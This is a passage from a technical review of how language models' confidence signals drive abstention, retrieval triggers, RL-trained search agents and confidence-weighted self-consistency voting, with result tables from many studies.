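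Giving a model the option to abstain can also cause it to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) replaced an "Unknown" option with an irrelevant word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models still chose it almost as often, within 6.2 percentage points. The extra option may also have caused some of the abstentions in phase 2, which would help explain why they were so poorly targeted.

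### Beyond multiple choice

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) found a similarly weak link using a different design that included short-answer questions. In its Delegate Game, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose past accuracy it had seen. Many models were more likely to delegate questions they had previously got wrong, even after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. This correlation never exceeded 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The correlation between delegating and the entropy of the model's earlier answer reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate that had been right every time.

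In the four-phase experiment, stated confidence was worse than token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, against 0.63 to 0.75). In all four models, though, it improved predictions of abstention, even when the regression already included token probability.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) followed this up in eight models. Four were reasoning models, and some of their questions required free-form answers. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence before it was told that it could either show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probability showed no such gap. In Gemma 4 31B, probes of the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC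 of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66.

High stated confidence is better evidence that a model will keep its answer than that the answer is right. This is a problem for a control loop that relies on stated confidence, because the wrong answers a model keeps will tend to be ones it gave with high confidence.

### Why doubt may fail to stop an answer

A model can have internal signs that it should abstain and still answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on questions with and without an available answer. Just before each model wrote its first token, they compared the raw scores of two tokens, the most likely token that could begin an answer and the most likely token that could begin a phrase such as "I don't know". The difference between the scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but on 27%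 of the unanswerable questions the answer token still scored higher.

The team then looked for the parts of each model that affected this difference. They found that parts in earlier layers increased the preference for answering, and that parts in later layers counteracted it, often too weakly to reverse it. Strengthening the later parts hardly reduced wrongful answers, even at 1,000 times their normal output. A small classifier trained on the activations of both groups of parts worked better, improving the accuracy of the decision to answer or abstain by 12.2 points. Here, too, the activations contained more useful information than the model used. These questions had no available answer, though, so the mechanism may differ when a model has a fact wrong.

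Reasoning models can act on a statement of confidence or doubt without making decisions that suit their ability. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" near the end of a model's reasoning. The model could then continue reasoning and either answer or call a tool. Across nine open models and two tasks, the sentence of doubt raised tool use by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with the confident one. But only 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's ability, meaning that it called the tool for problems it had failed alone or answered those it had solved. Changing decisions at random would have done 2 percentage points worse. The inserted sentence contained no information about the problem, so to choose better, the model would have had to check the sentence against its own ability.

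### When mistakes or help have a price

Whether a model should answer also depends on the penalty for being wrong, which models take into account poorly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, giving them one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is about 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models' abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

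Here the model had to work out the threshold from the penalty, whereas in phase 4 the prompt stated it, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The researchers also applied the correct threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a very difficult exam with high penalties, this improved the scores of all ten models. But because the models were overconfident, all ten still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

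*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also ask for help when doing so is sure to lower their score. Seven open models could either answer a question themselves or consult an expert, losing points for a fee and for waiting. All seven were more likely to ask for help when their confidence was lower. At the highest penalty, even a correct expert answer scored less than a wrong answer of the model's own, but the models still asked for help 20.8% to 94.1% of the time. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased the rate of requests by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a drop of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

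Part of the difficulty is working out the value of each choice. In a purely numerical version of the task, models chose the better action 58.5% to 69.0% of the time when given accuracies and costs, and 83.4% to 99.7% of the time when given the expected score of each action. Adding expected scores to the prompt worked less well for real questions, and in three models it lowered accuracy on the questions they answered themselves by up to 35.6 points.

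A study by You and colleagues avoided this side effect by leaving the choice to outside software. In a separate test with eight models, they kept the models' and expert's answers fixed and let a rule choose between them using confidence, expert accuracy and cost. The rule scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. A simpler rule that replaced the confidence in each answer with the model's average accuracy did at least as well, so the improvement came from weighing the costs correctly, and the confidence in each answer added nothing.

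## Looking things up when uncertain

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages that match the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then answers using both the passages and what it learned in training. Usually the software searches once per question, before the model starts writing. A control loop can instead search only when a confidence signal is low, sometimes in the middle of an answer. This saves time and money, and it can prevent some wrong answers, because an unnecessary search sometimes makes the model's answer worse.

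### How extra passages do harm

Passages that don't contain the answer to a question can keep a model from giving an answer it would otherwise have given. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) tested this by asking a base model factual questions with and without related documents that lacked the answer. Adding the documents lowered scores by 30–40% relative to the scores without them. Training the model on questions accompanied by irrelevant text reduced the drop to 10%.

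Adding distracting passages to the one that contains the answer can make a model less accurate. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports this for a small model called nanochat, which did worst when the answer passage was placed between distracting ones.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces this interference inside models by adding sentences on unrelated subjects, such as "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." The models still built their usual internal representation of the question's subject. But some attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, attended to the irrelevant sentence and gave less support to the right answer.

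A search can therefore break right answers as well as fix wrong ones. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, propose searching only if

P(ret) × P(gen) > P(param).

P(ret) is the chance that the search finds the right passages, and P(gen) is the chance that the model then answers correctly from them. P(param) is the chance that the model answers correctly from memory. If the search succeeds 70% of the time and the model uses good passages correctly 80% of the time, searching gives a right answer 56% of the time. The model should then search whenever its answer from memory is less than 56% likely to be right.

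This rule is a special case of the threshold (*r* − *c*)/(*r* + *b*) from the first section, in which searching carries no penalty (*c* = 0) and works equally well whether or not the model already knew the answer. The fix rate *r* is then 0.56 and the break rate *b* is 0.44. Real break rates are probably lower, because the rule assumes that a model never answers correctly after a failed search, but it could still answer from memory.

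A confidence signal estimates only P(param). The other two probabilities depend on the documents, the search engine, the query and the model's ability to ignore distractions. If no available document contains the answer, searching can only distract the model, even when it is very unsure.

### Searching in the middle of an answer

A long answer may need facts that the question doesn't mention, so a single search at the start can miss them. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, which checks each sentence before accepting it:

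1. The model drafts the next sentence without using retrieved passages.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the software accepts the draft.
3. If any token falls below θ, the software turns the draft into a query and runs a search.
4. The model writes the sentence again with the new passages in its prompt.

With θ at 0 the software never searches, and with θ at 1 it searches for every sentence.

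Jiang and colleagues found that the draft makes a much better query than the text before it, since it shows what the model is about to write. But searching with a wrong draft can return misleading pages. In their example, the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", although he attended the University of Delaware. A search for that sentence may return pages that connect Biden with Pennsylvania, which could make the mistake look right.

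To avoid this, FLARE can delete the doubtful words from the query, leaving "Joe Biden attended", or have another model write a question that those words would answer, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

Both methods work only if the wrong words have a low probability. If the model gives "Pennsylvania" and every other word in the sentence a high probability, the software doesn't search. If "Pennsylvania" has a high probability but another word has a low one, the software searches with "Pennsylvania" still in the shortened query. A harmless choice of wording can also trigger a search, because FLARE uses the lowest token probability in the sentence to decide whether to search.

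Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, tried to reduce such false alarms by scoring each token on more than its uncertainty. The score of token *t* is

*H*ₜ × *a*ₜ × *s*ₜ.

*H*ₜ is the entropy at that position. *a*ₜ is the largest attention weight that any later token gives to token *t*. This weight is between 0 and 1 and indicates how strongly the model draws on token *t*. *s*ₜ is 0 for stopwords (common words such as "the") and 1 for all other tokens. At an entropy of 1.5, a stopword scores 0, while a name scores 0.6 if *a*ₜ is 0.4 and 0.03 if *a*ₜ is 0.02. The software searches when a score exceeds a threshold.

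DRAGIN also builds its query differently, using the earlier words that received the most attention from the flagged token, in their original order. The flagged token isn't part of the query, so a wrong name at that position can't misdirect the search. DRAGIN then cuts the text off at the flagged token and lets the model continue with the new passages. But its score still depends on entropy, which doesn't separate missing knowledge from inherent randomness, as *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also notes.

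SeaKR estimates the model's uncertainty from its internal activations. *Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Ai and colleagues, 2025) explains that SeaKR searches when this uncertainty passes a threshold, then ranks the passages by how much each could reduce it. The ranking could favor a passage that makes the model sure of a wrong answer, because that also reduces its uncertainty.

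In Self-RAG, developers train the model to write special "reflection tokens", one of which makes the software run a search. According to Lin and colleagues, other reflection tokens indicate whether a passage is relevant and whether it supports the answer. Self-RAG requires retraining the model, so developers can't add it to a model they reach only through a company's interface.

FLARE was first tested on GPT-3.5, and DRAGIN on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Both methods did well against searching at fixed intervals, but those models are now several generations old. Later comparisons are more informative because they test the same triggers on newer models and against simpler alternatives.

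### One decision for the whole question

Decide Then Retrieve uses a simpler loop. The model answers the whole question from memory, and the software scores the answer and searches only if the score exceeds a threshold. The score is the negative logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so higher values mean more doubt. Chen and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, which correspond to mean token probabilities of 99.9%, 99.5% and 99.0%, so the software searched unless the model was almost certain of every token.

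The method also searches twice, once with the question and once with a passage the model writes as a guess, and prefers documents that match both. With Qwen2.5-72B at the middle threshold, an average of 40.5% of answers across five question sets exactly matched a reference answer, compared with 38.8% for an ordinary search on every question. Better document selection could explain part of that gain.

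Comparing thresholds within the same method better isolates the effect of the trigger. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, searching for 54% of the questions instead of 71% raised exact matches from 66.2% to 67.2%. On HotpotQA, searching for 73% instead of 84% lowered exact matches from 40.7% to 39.9%. This fits the rule above, because the model could answer 62.5% of the TriviaQA questions from memory but only 25.3% of the HotpotQA questions.

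Chen and colleagues also tested the alternative of asking a model whether it needed to search, and how well this worked depended heavily on the model. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 requested a search for only 0.1% of questions, though it answered fewer than a quarter correctly without one. The 72-billion-parameter version requested a search for 51.4% of questions and reached 38.5% accuracy, close to the 38.8% it reached by searching every time.

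### Simple scores against elaborate pipelines

Most new triggers come with a new way of searching, which makes it hard to tell what the trigger contributes. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 questions from each of six datasets. Eight were published retrieval systems, including FLARE, DRAGIN and SeaKR. The other 27 used general uncertainty scores in a simple loop. The model first answered from memory, then a small classifier trained on other questions used the score to decide whether to run a single search.

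The table compares DRAGIN with one of the simple scores, the highest token entropy in the answer. An answer counts as right if it contains the reference answer. The first three datasets contain single-hop questions, which need one fact, and the last three contain multi-hop questions, which require combining several.

| Dataset | Never search (% right) | Always search (% right) | Maximum entropy (% right) | Searches per question with maximum entropy | DRAGIN (% right) |
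|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 0.73 | 48.0 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 1.00 | 29.8 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 0.22 | 66.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 0.95 | 45.6 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 0.99 | 43.0 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 13.4 |

On TriviaQA, accuracy was 63.6% without searching and 61.0% when the model always searched. The entropy trigger searched for about a fifth of the questions and reached 65.0%. On four of the other datasets, it searched almost every time, so its results were nearly the same as those of always searching. A trigger can improve on always or never searching only where some questions need a search and others don't. The gains are also small, since one percentage point is five questions.

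On single-hop questions, the simple scores matched or beat the elaborate systems with much less computation. Maximum entropy needed at most two model calls per question, while DRAGIN needed more than four. The most demanding version of Rowen, which compares answers across languages and models, needed 53 to 55. The published counts seem to leave out the extra samples that agreement scores require, because the count for every simple score is one plus its number of searches. This omission doesn't affect entropy's advantage, since entropy needs no extra samples.

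Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe the simple scores as comparable to the elaborate systems on multi-hop questions, but DRAGIN scored 8 points higher than maximum entropy on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A likely reason is that DRAGIN searched about three times per question there. When a question depends on two facts, the software may have to find the first before it can formulate a search for the second.

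The researchers also tested how well each system's signal predicted whether the model could answer from memory. DRAGIN's AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.58, close to chance, although it gave some of the best answers. SeaKR's signal predicted better, with an AUROC of 0.77 on SQuAD and 0.78 on TriviaQA, but on Natural Questions SeaKR answered only 40.6% correctly, less than the model did without searching. DRAGIN's results probably come more from repeated searches and good queries than from detecting when the model can answer from memory. Higher accuracy from a system that searches when confidence is low is therefore weak evidence that its confidence signal works.

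The researchers also tested the simple scores on new kinds of questions. When they trained the classifier on one dataset and used it on another, accuracy usually fell by less than 4%. But the classifier became less reliable at identifying questions the model could answer without searching, and it tended to trigger more searches. Extra searches protect accuracy when searching mostly helps, but they remove much of the benefit of searching selectively.

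### Stated confidence in commercial models

In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) ran a similar test on much newer models in July 2026. The interface they used for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 provided no usable token probabilities, so they relied on the models' stated confidence. Each model first gave a provisional answer and its confidence. If the confidence was below a threshold, the software retrieved up to five passages and the model answered again. Otherwise, the provisional answer was final.

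The researchers chose each model's threshold on separate questions and then tested the system on 500 questions from each of the same six datasets. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | F1 | Tokens per question | Passages per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 529 | 0 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 1,202 | 4.97 |
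| Retrieve at random, at the same rate as confidence routing | 0.459 | 1,037 | 3.93 |
| Retrieve when stated confidence is low | 0.483 | 1,540 | 3.95 |
| Choose the better result each time (oracle) | 0.523 | 1,055 | 3.97 |

The oracle chooses using both results, so no real system could use it. Its gain of 0.056 over always retrieving is the most that routing could achieve with these answers. Confidence routing gained 0.016. It used 20.4% fewer passages but 28.2% more tokens, because requesting a provisional answer added more tokens than skipping passages saved.

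Low confidence only modestly predicted whether retrieval would improve the answer's F1 (AUROC 0.628). This is harder to predict than correctness, because retrieval improved the answer for only 35.4% of questions. Some of the others were questions the model could answer alone, and some were questions it couldn't answer even with the passages. Confidence can't easily separate the latter from questions that retrieval would fix.

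Some of the 0.016 gain can't come from routing. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-5.5 fell below its threshold on every question, so the software always retrieved, yet F1 was still 0.015 higher than under the always-retrieve policy. Across all six datasets, the software retrieved for 98.5% of GPT-5.5's questions, and the average gain was 0.016, the same as the average for all three models. Differences in the prompts or random variation between runs could account for this. The comparison with random retrieval has the same weakness, since Sah and colleagues assembled the random-retrieval results from those of the two fixed policies, without asking for provisional answers.

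The significance tests are also a reason for caution. Confidence routing differed significantly from always retrieving in only three of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, and always retrieving did better in one of those. One of the two where routing did better was GPT-5.5 on Natural Questions, where the software skipped retrieval for only 1.2% of questions.

A further analysis removes much of the difference in prompts by taking the answers from the two fixed policies and using stated confidence only to choose between them. At Gemini's threshold, this gave an F1 of 0.500 with retrieval for 62.6% of questions. Gemini's average under constant retrieval, calculated from the published results for each dataset, was also 0.500 on almost the same questions. Random retrieval at the same rates would have given about 0.48. Gemini's stated confidence therefore identified questions that didn't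 need passages, but skipping retrieval on them only reduced the number of searches and didn't raise accuracy.

Even the highest confidence threshold can't catch errors that a model makes while stating complete certainty. For both GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the best threshold was 1.0, so the software skipped retrieval only when the model stated complete certainty. GPT-5.5 rarely did, but Gemini did so for more than a third of questions. On Natural Questions, Gemini stated complete certainty more than half the time, and confidence routing scored 0.046 lower than always retrieving. Some of the losses came from such confident errors.

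### Training the signal

If a model's existing signals are poor guides to when it should search, training might improve them. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. They trained one version of a model to state its confidence after answering, and another to write an "uncertain" marker during its reasoning.

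For stated confidence *p*, the reward was 2*p* − *p*² if the answer was right and −*p*² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is

*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*².

This is highest when *p* equals *q*, so the model scores best by stating its real chance of being right. A wrong answer lowers the score by 1 when given with full confidence, but by only 0.04 when given with a confidence of 0.2.

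A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without it and earned 0 with it. If writing the marker doesn't affect the answer, and *q* is the probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is 7*q* − 2 without the marker and 3.5*q* with it. Writing the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when *q* is below 4/7, or about 57%. The reward builds this threshold into the model, although the developers might want a different one for an expensive search. During use, a small probe reads the activations around the marker and makes the final decision on whether to search.

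The training reduced the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.5 from 88.5% to 3.2%. With the marker and its probe, the software sent 88.2% of wrong answers to retrieval on one set of questions, compared with 15.1% before training.

Guo, Gu and colleagues then compared both versions with older triggers on 500 questions from each of five datasets. Every system answered without searching, then could search once and answer again.

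| System | Exact matches (%) | Questions searched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 25.9 | 0 |
| Always search | 28.4 | 100 |
| FLARE | 20.8 | 99.0 |
| DRAGIN | 32.7 | 76.8 |
| Stated confidence, untrained | 21.8 | 13.1 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 41.6 | 48.1 |
| Uncertainty marker, trained | 40.9 | 61.4 |

FLARE searched almost every time and did worse than never searching. It searches whenever any single token is improbable, so a newer model that writes longer answers will trigger it more easily. The untrained model reported low confidence too rarely to benefit, and prompting it for a score or a marker did not work as well as training it.

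The trained models' large lead is harder to interpret. On Natural Questions, the original model had 29.2% exact matches without searching and 25.4% when it always searched. The version with trained confidence had 52.4% and searched for only 25.0% of the questions. Better timing of searches is an implausible explanation for the whole 23.2-point gain over the original model without searching. About 93% of the searches would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one, even though always searching made the original model worse.

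The training may have improved how the model answers or uses passages. In a separate test without retrieval, training the stated confidence raised exact matches only from 24.5% to 27.4%, so better answers from memory probably explain just a small part of the gain. The main comparison also doesn't test the trained models with constant searching or with random searching at the same rate, controls that could settle this.

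### When reasoning models should search

Reasoning models pose a new problem of when to search, because a chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens before a missing fact matters. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, divided the reasoning into steps averaging 127 tokens and considered a search only between steps, which avoids interrupting the model partway through an inference.

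The trigger combines the model's stated confidence in its current conclusion, agreement among three sampled continuations, and a measure of how well the document collection covers the names mentioned in the step. The coverage measure comes from the documents, so it adds information that the model's confidence doesn't contain. A small network takes as input the combined score, the reasoning so far, and earlier searches. It was trained with reinforcement learning to reach a high F1 with few searches and little delay.

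The researchers tested the method on MuSiQue with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and included a control with random timing.

| Search policy | F1 (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 48.7 | 0 |
| Once, before reasoning | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| At random moments | 62.7 | 1.8 |
| After every sentence | 65.4 | 3.4 |
| When the learned policy triggers | 71.2 | 1.8 |

Searching at random moments gained 14.0 points over never searching, and choosing the moments gained another 8.5. The second gain is better evidence for a trigger than a comparison with constant searching, because the random and chosen policies searched equally often. Removing stated confidence from the trigger's score lowered performance by 2.8 points, removing document coverage lowered it by 2.1, and removing agreement lowered it by 0.9. Replacing the learned threshold with a fixed one lowered performance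 by 2.3 points and required more searches, which fits the earlier finding that the value of an intervention varies within a run.

Some searches still did harm. According to Guo, Wu and Yiu, 31% of failures involved passages retrieved while the model was exploring possible strategies, and 18% involved passages that contradicted sound reasoning. The correlation between the score and the benefit of a search fell from 0.72 to 0.68 after the first search, and it fell further in chains with three or more searches.

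### Agents that learn when to search

Newer search agents often have no separate trigger for searching. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how systems moved from searching after every step, to using confidence triggers like those above, to learning when to search through reinforcement learning. The newer agents write search requests as part of their reasoning, and training reinforces the patterns of requests that lead to good answers. Any confidence signal they use is implicit in the model's activations, so developers can't simply adjust a threshold.

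What such an agent learns depends on the reward. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined Search-R1, which is rewarded only for right answers. A version built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model searched for every question, although it could answer 27.6% of them from memory. This happened because the reward didn't penalize searching, which made it worthwhile whenever it fixed more answers than it broke.

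Penalizing searches creates the opposite problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes several methods that reward both correct answers and limited searching. Lin, Chen and colleagues tested a simple version in which each search reduced the reward for a right answer by 0.05. The agents learned to skip many searches they needed, and exact matches fell from 38.1% to 33.2% with one small model and from 40.7% to 36.2% with another.

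*SAAS* (2026) tries to avoid this by penalizing only unnecessary searches. During training, the agent attempts each question several times with search off and several times with it on. If it succeeds often enough without searching, the method penalizes searches on that question. The method repeats this comparison throughout training, because a question that needs a search early on may not need one later. It also trains reasoning first and adds the penalties afterwards, because an agent penalized too early can learn to avoid searching altogether.

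AdaSearch trains a model to decide whether to search separately from training it to answer. In the first stage, the model practices answering questions both from memory and with a search engine. The software then samples several answers from memory to each training question and labels the question as answerable from memory if at least half are right. In the second stage, the model learns to predict this label after reasoning about what it knows. Because the label measures the model's actual success, the model learns a form of confidence that depends on its own abilities.

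This cut searches by 34–38% compared with Search-R1, while exact-match accuracy fell by 2.1 points with one model and 1.7 with the other. When they chose to answer from memory, the first model was right only 45.1% of the time and the second 53.0%. Both models often misjudged what they knew, but the small drop in overall accuracy suggests that searching would not have fixed most of their wrong answers from memory.

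## Sampling several answers and using their agreement

Self-consistency uses extra computation to ask the model the same question several times, without giving it new information as a search would. The software samples several chains of thought and returns the most common final answer. This relies on the right answer turning up more often than any particular wrong one.

### When a vote helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of *n* samples is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* samples are right is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* samples out of *n*. Adding this up for every *k* above *n*/2 gives the chance that the majority is right.

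| Chance that one sample is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |

Voting returns the model's most likely answer more often than a single sample does, even when that answer is wrong. In the second row, a vote over 15 samples returns the wrong answer 79% of the time. If a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as the wrong votes are split among different answers.

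The benefit of majority voting depends on how a model's errors are spread across questions. If a model has an 80% chance of being right on every two-answer question, a vote of five raises its accuracy to 94%. Another model might also average 80% on 100 such questions, but have a 95% chance of being right on 80 of them and a 20% chance on the other 20. A vote of five raises its accuracy only to 81%, and a very large vote brings it back to 80%, because the majority will almost certainly be wrong on the 20 hard questions. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

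### Stopping once the lead is safe

Drawing a fixed number of samples wastes computation on easy questions. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, a method that draws one sample at a time and stops when further samples are unlikely to change the most common answer.

Let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the number of votes for the two most common answers so far, and let θ be the leading answer's true share of the votes that go to either of them. If every value of θ is equally plausible before any votes, θ then follows a Beta(*v*₁ + 1, *v*₂ + 1) distribution after these votes. The software stops sampling when the probability that θ exceeds one half is above 0.95, or after 40 samples.

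In this run, the model answers a mathematics problem with 12 every time except once.

| Sample | Answer | Votes for 12 and 15 | Probability that 12 is truly ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1–0 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 12 | 2–0 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 15 | 2–1 | 0.688 |
| 4 | 12 | 3–1 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 12 | 4–1 | 0.891 |
| 6 | 12 | 5–1 | 0.938 |
| 7 | 12 | 6–1 | 0.965, so sampling stops |

Without the dissenting vote, the software would have stopped after four samples, at 0.969. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rule cut the average number of samples from 40 to 10 and lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 76.2%.

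If the software checks for agreement after every sample, it may stop too early because the first few answers happen to match. For example, if a model gives each of two answers half the time, the first four samples will all agree one time in eight. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews newer rules whose guarantees hold however often the software checks. These rules, too, guarantee only that an answer is the model's most common one, not that it is correct.

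Other methods save computation by changing how they generate samples. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) generates one chain first, finds promising points to branch, and samples only the continuations from those points. With three reasoning models, this matched ordinary voting while using 7–30% fewer tokens.

### Giving some votes more weight

Ordinary voting counts every chain equally, regardless of its confidence. A weighted vote adds up the confidence scores of the chains that reached each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. In CISC, a method described in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, a chain's weight comes from its probability, corrected for length.

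Weighting answers works only if the signal can separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which an ordinary AUROC may not measure. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with ten answers to each of two questions. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten score 1. One answer to the second is right, and all ten score 0. The AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.9, but the scores cannot help choose among the answers to either question.

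Zhou's team tested four scores based on token probabilities with five reasoning models, including two from the Gemma 4 family. Every score was better at predicting which questions a model tended to get right than which of its answers to the same question were right. For GPT-OSS-20B, the scores were close to chance at the second task.

Weighting votes by confidence may not change the result, even if every correct chain gets a higher weight than every wrong one. If four chains give the same wrong answer with a weight of 1 each, and one gives the right answer with a weight of 2, the wrong answer wins by 4 to 2.

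Zhou and colleagues also found that signs of a question's difficulty appear early in a chain, while the weaker signs that an answer is right appear mostly near the end. Their method, TACS, uses early confidence to decide how many chains to sample and late confidence to weight the votes. On contest mathematics and graduate-level science questions, it used 17.6% of the tokens needed for a plain vote of 256 chains and reached 79.5% accuracy, against 78.7% for the plain vote, though the gain in accuracy varied by model.

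### Abandoning weak chains

*Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, which can drop a chain before the model has finished writing it. DeepConf scores each token by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the *k* most likely candidates. The score is high when one candidate dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities. For example, it is 3.46 when four candidates have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, but 1.39 when each has a probability of 0.25.

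The more aggressive version of the loop works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 complete chains for the question. The software averages the token scores over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and records each chain's lowest average.
2. It sets a threshold that only about the top tenth of these chains would pass.
3. The model starts new chains, and the software abandons any chain whose current average falls below the threshold.
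4. The surviving chains cast weighted votes. Sampling stops when one answer holds 95% of the total weight, or after 512 chains.

The table shows results on two mathematics contests from 2025, AIME and HMMT. DeepSeek-8B is a small model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and contest | One chain (% right) | Vote of 512 (% right) | DeepConf (% right) | Tokens saved against the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
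| DeepSeek-8B, AIME | 76.9 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 58.1 | 69.8 | 77.6 | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 51.9 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME | 91.8 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 78.9 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 76% |

The savings are large partly because generating 512 chains for a vote takes so many tokens. Even with DeepConf, GPT-OSS-120B used about 1.6 million tokens per AIME problem. The accuracy gains are less certain, since each contest has only 30 problems and a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points. Strict filtering can also lower accuracy. When only the end of each finished chain was scored, keeping the most confident tenth lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong reasoning.

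DeepConf compares chains for the same question, the kind of comparison for which Zhou's team found token confidence weakest. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined 8,000 chains from one small reasoning model and found that DeepConf's score mostly reflected chain length. Ranking the chains by length alone worked at least as well as any confidence score, and DeepConf's score was no better than chance after correcting for length. One likely reason is that a longer chain has more windows, so there are more chances for one of them to have a low average.

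Later comparisons disagree about how much the weighting helps. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), DeepConf-style weights barely changed the outcome of votes among 128 chains. On web-browsing tasks, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) measured 43.8% success with DeepConf and 43.2% with a plain vote. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports that weights based on how confidence changes along the chain gained 5.4% over plain voting. The evidence that confidence can reduce the computation a vote needs is stronger than the evidence that it makes the vote more accurate.

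### What voting adds to strong models

Stronger models give more consistent answers to the same question, so voting has less to correct. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test and sampled five answers to each. GPT-5 gave the same answer all five times on 92.8% of the questions. Voting raised its accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%, correcting 18 wrong answers without changing any correct answers to wrong ones.

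Ku calls gains of this size negligible, but the 18 fixes corrected about two thirds of the 28 errors in GPT-5's first samples. GPT-5's starting accuracy may have been unusually low, however, because it scored 98.8% with a single answer in another of Ku's tests. Claude Opus 4 had 13 fixes and 4 breaks. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had 98 fixes and 58 breaks, and gained 3.9 points.

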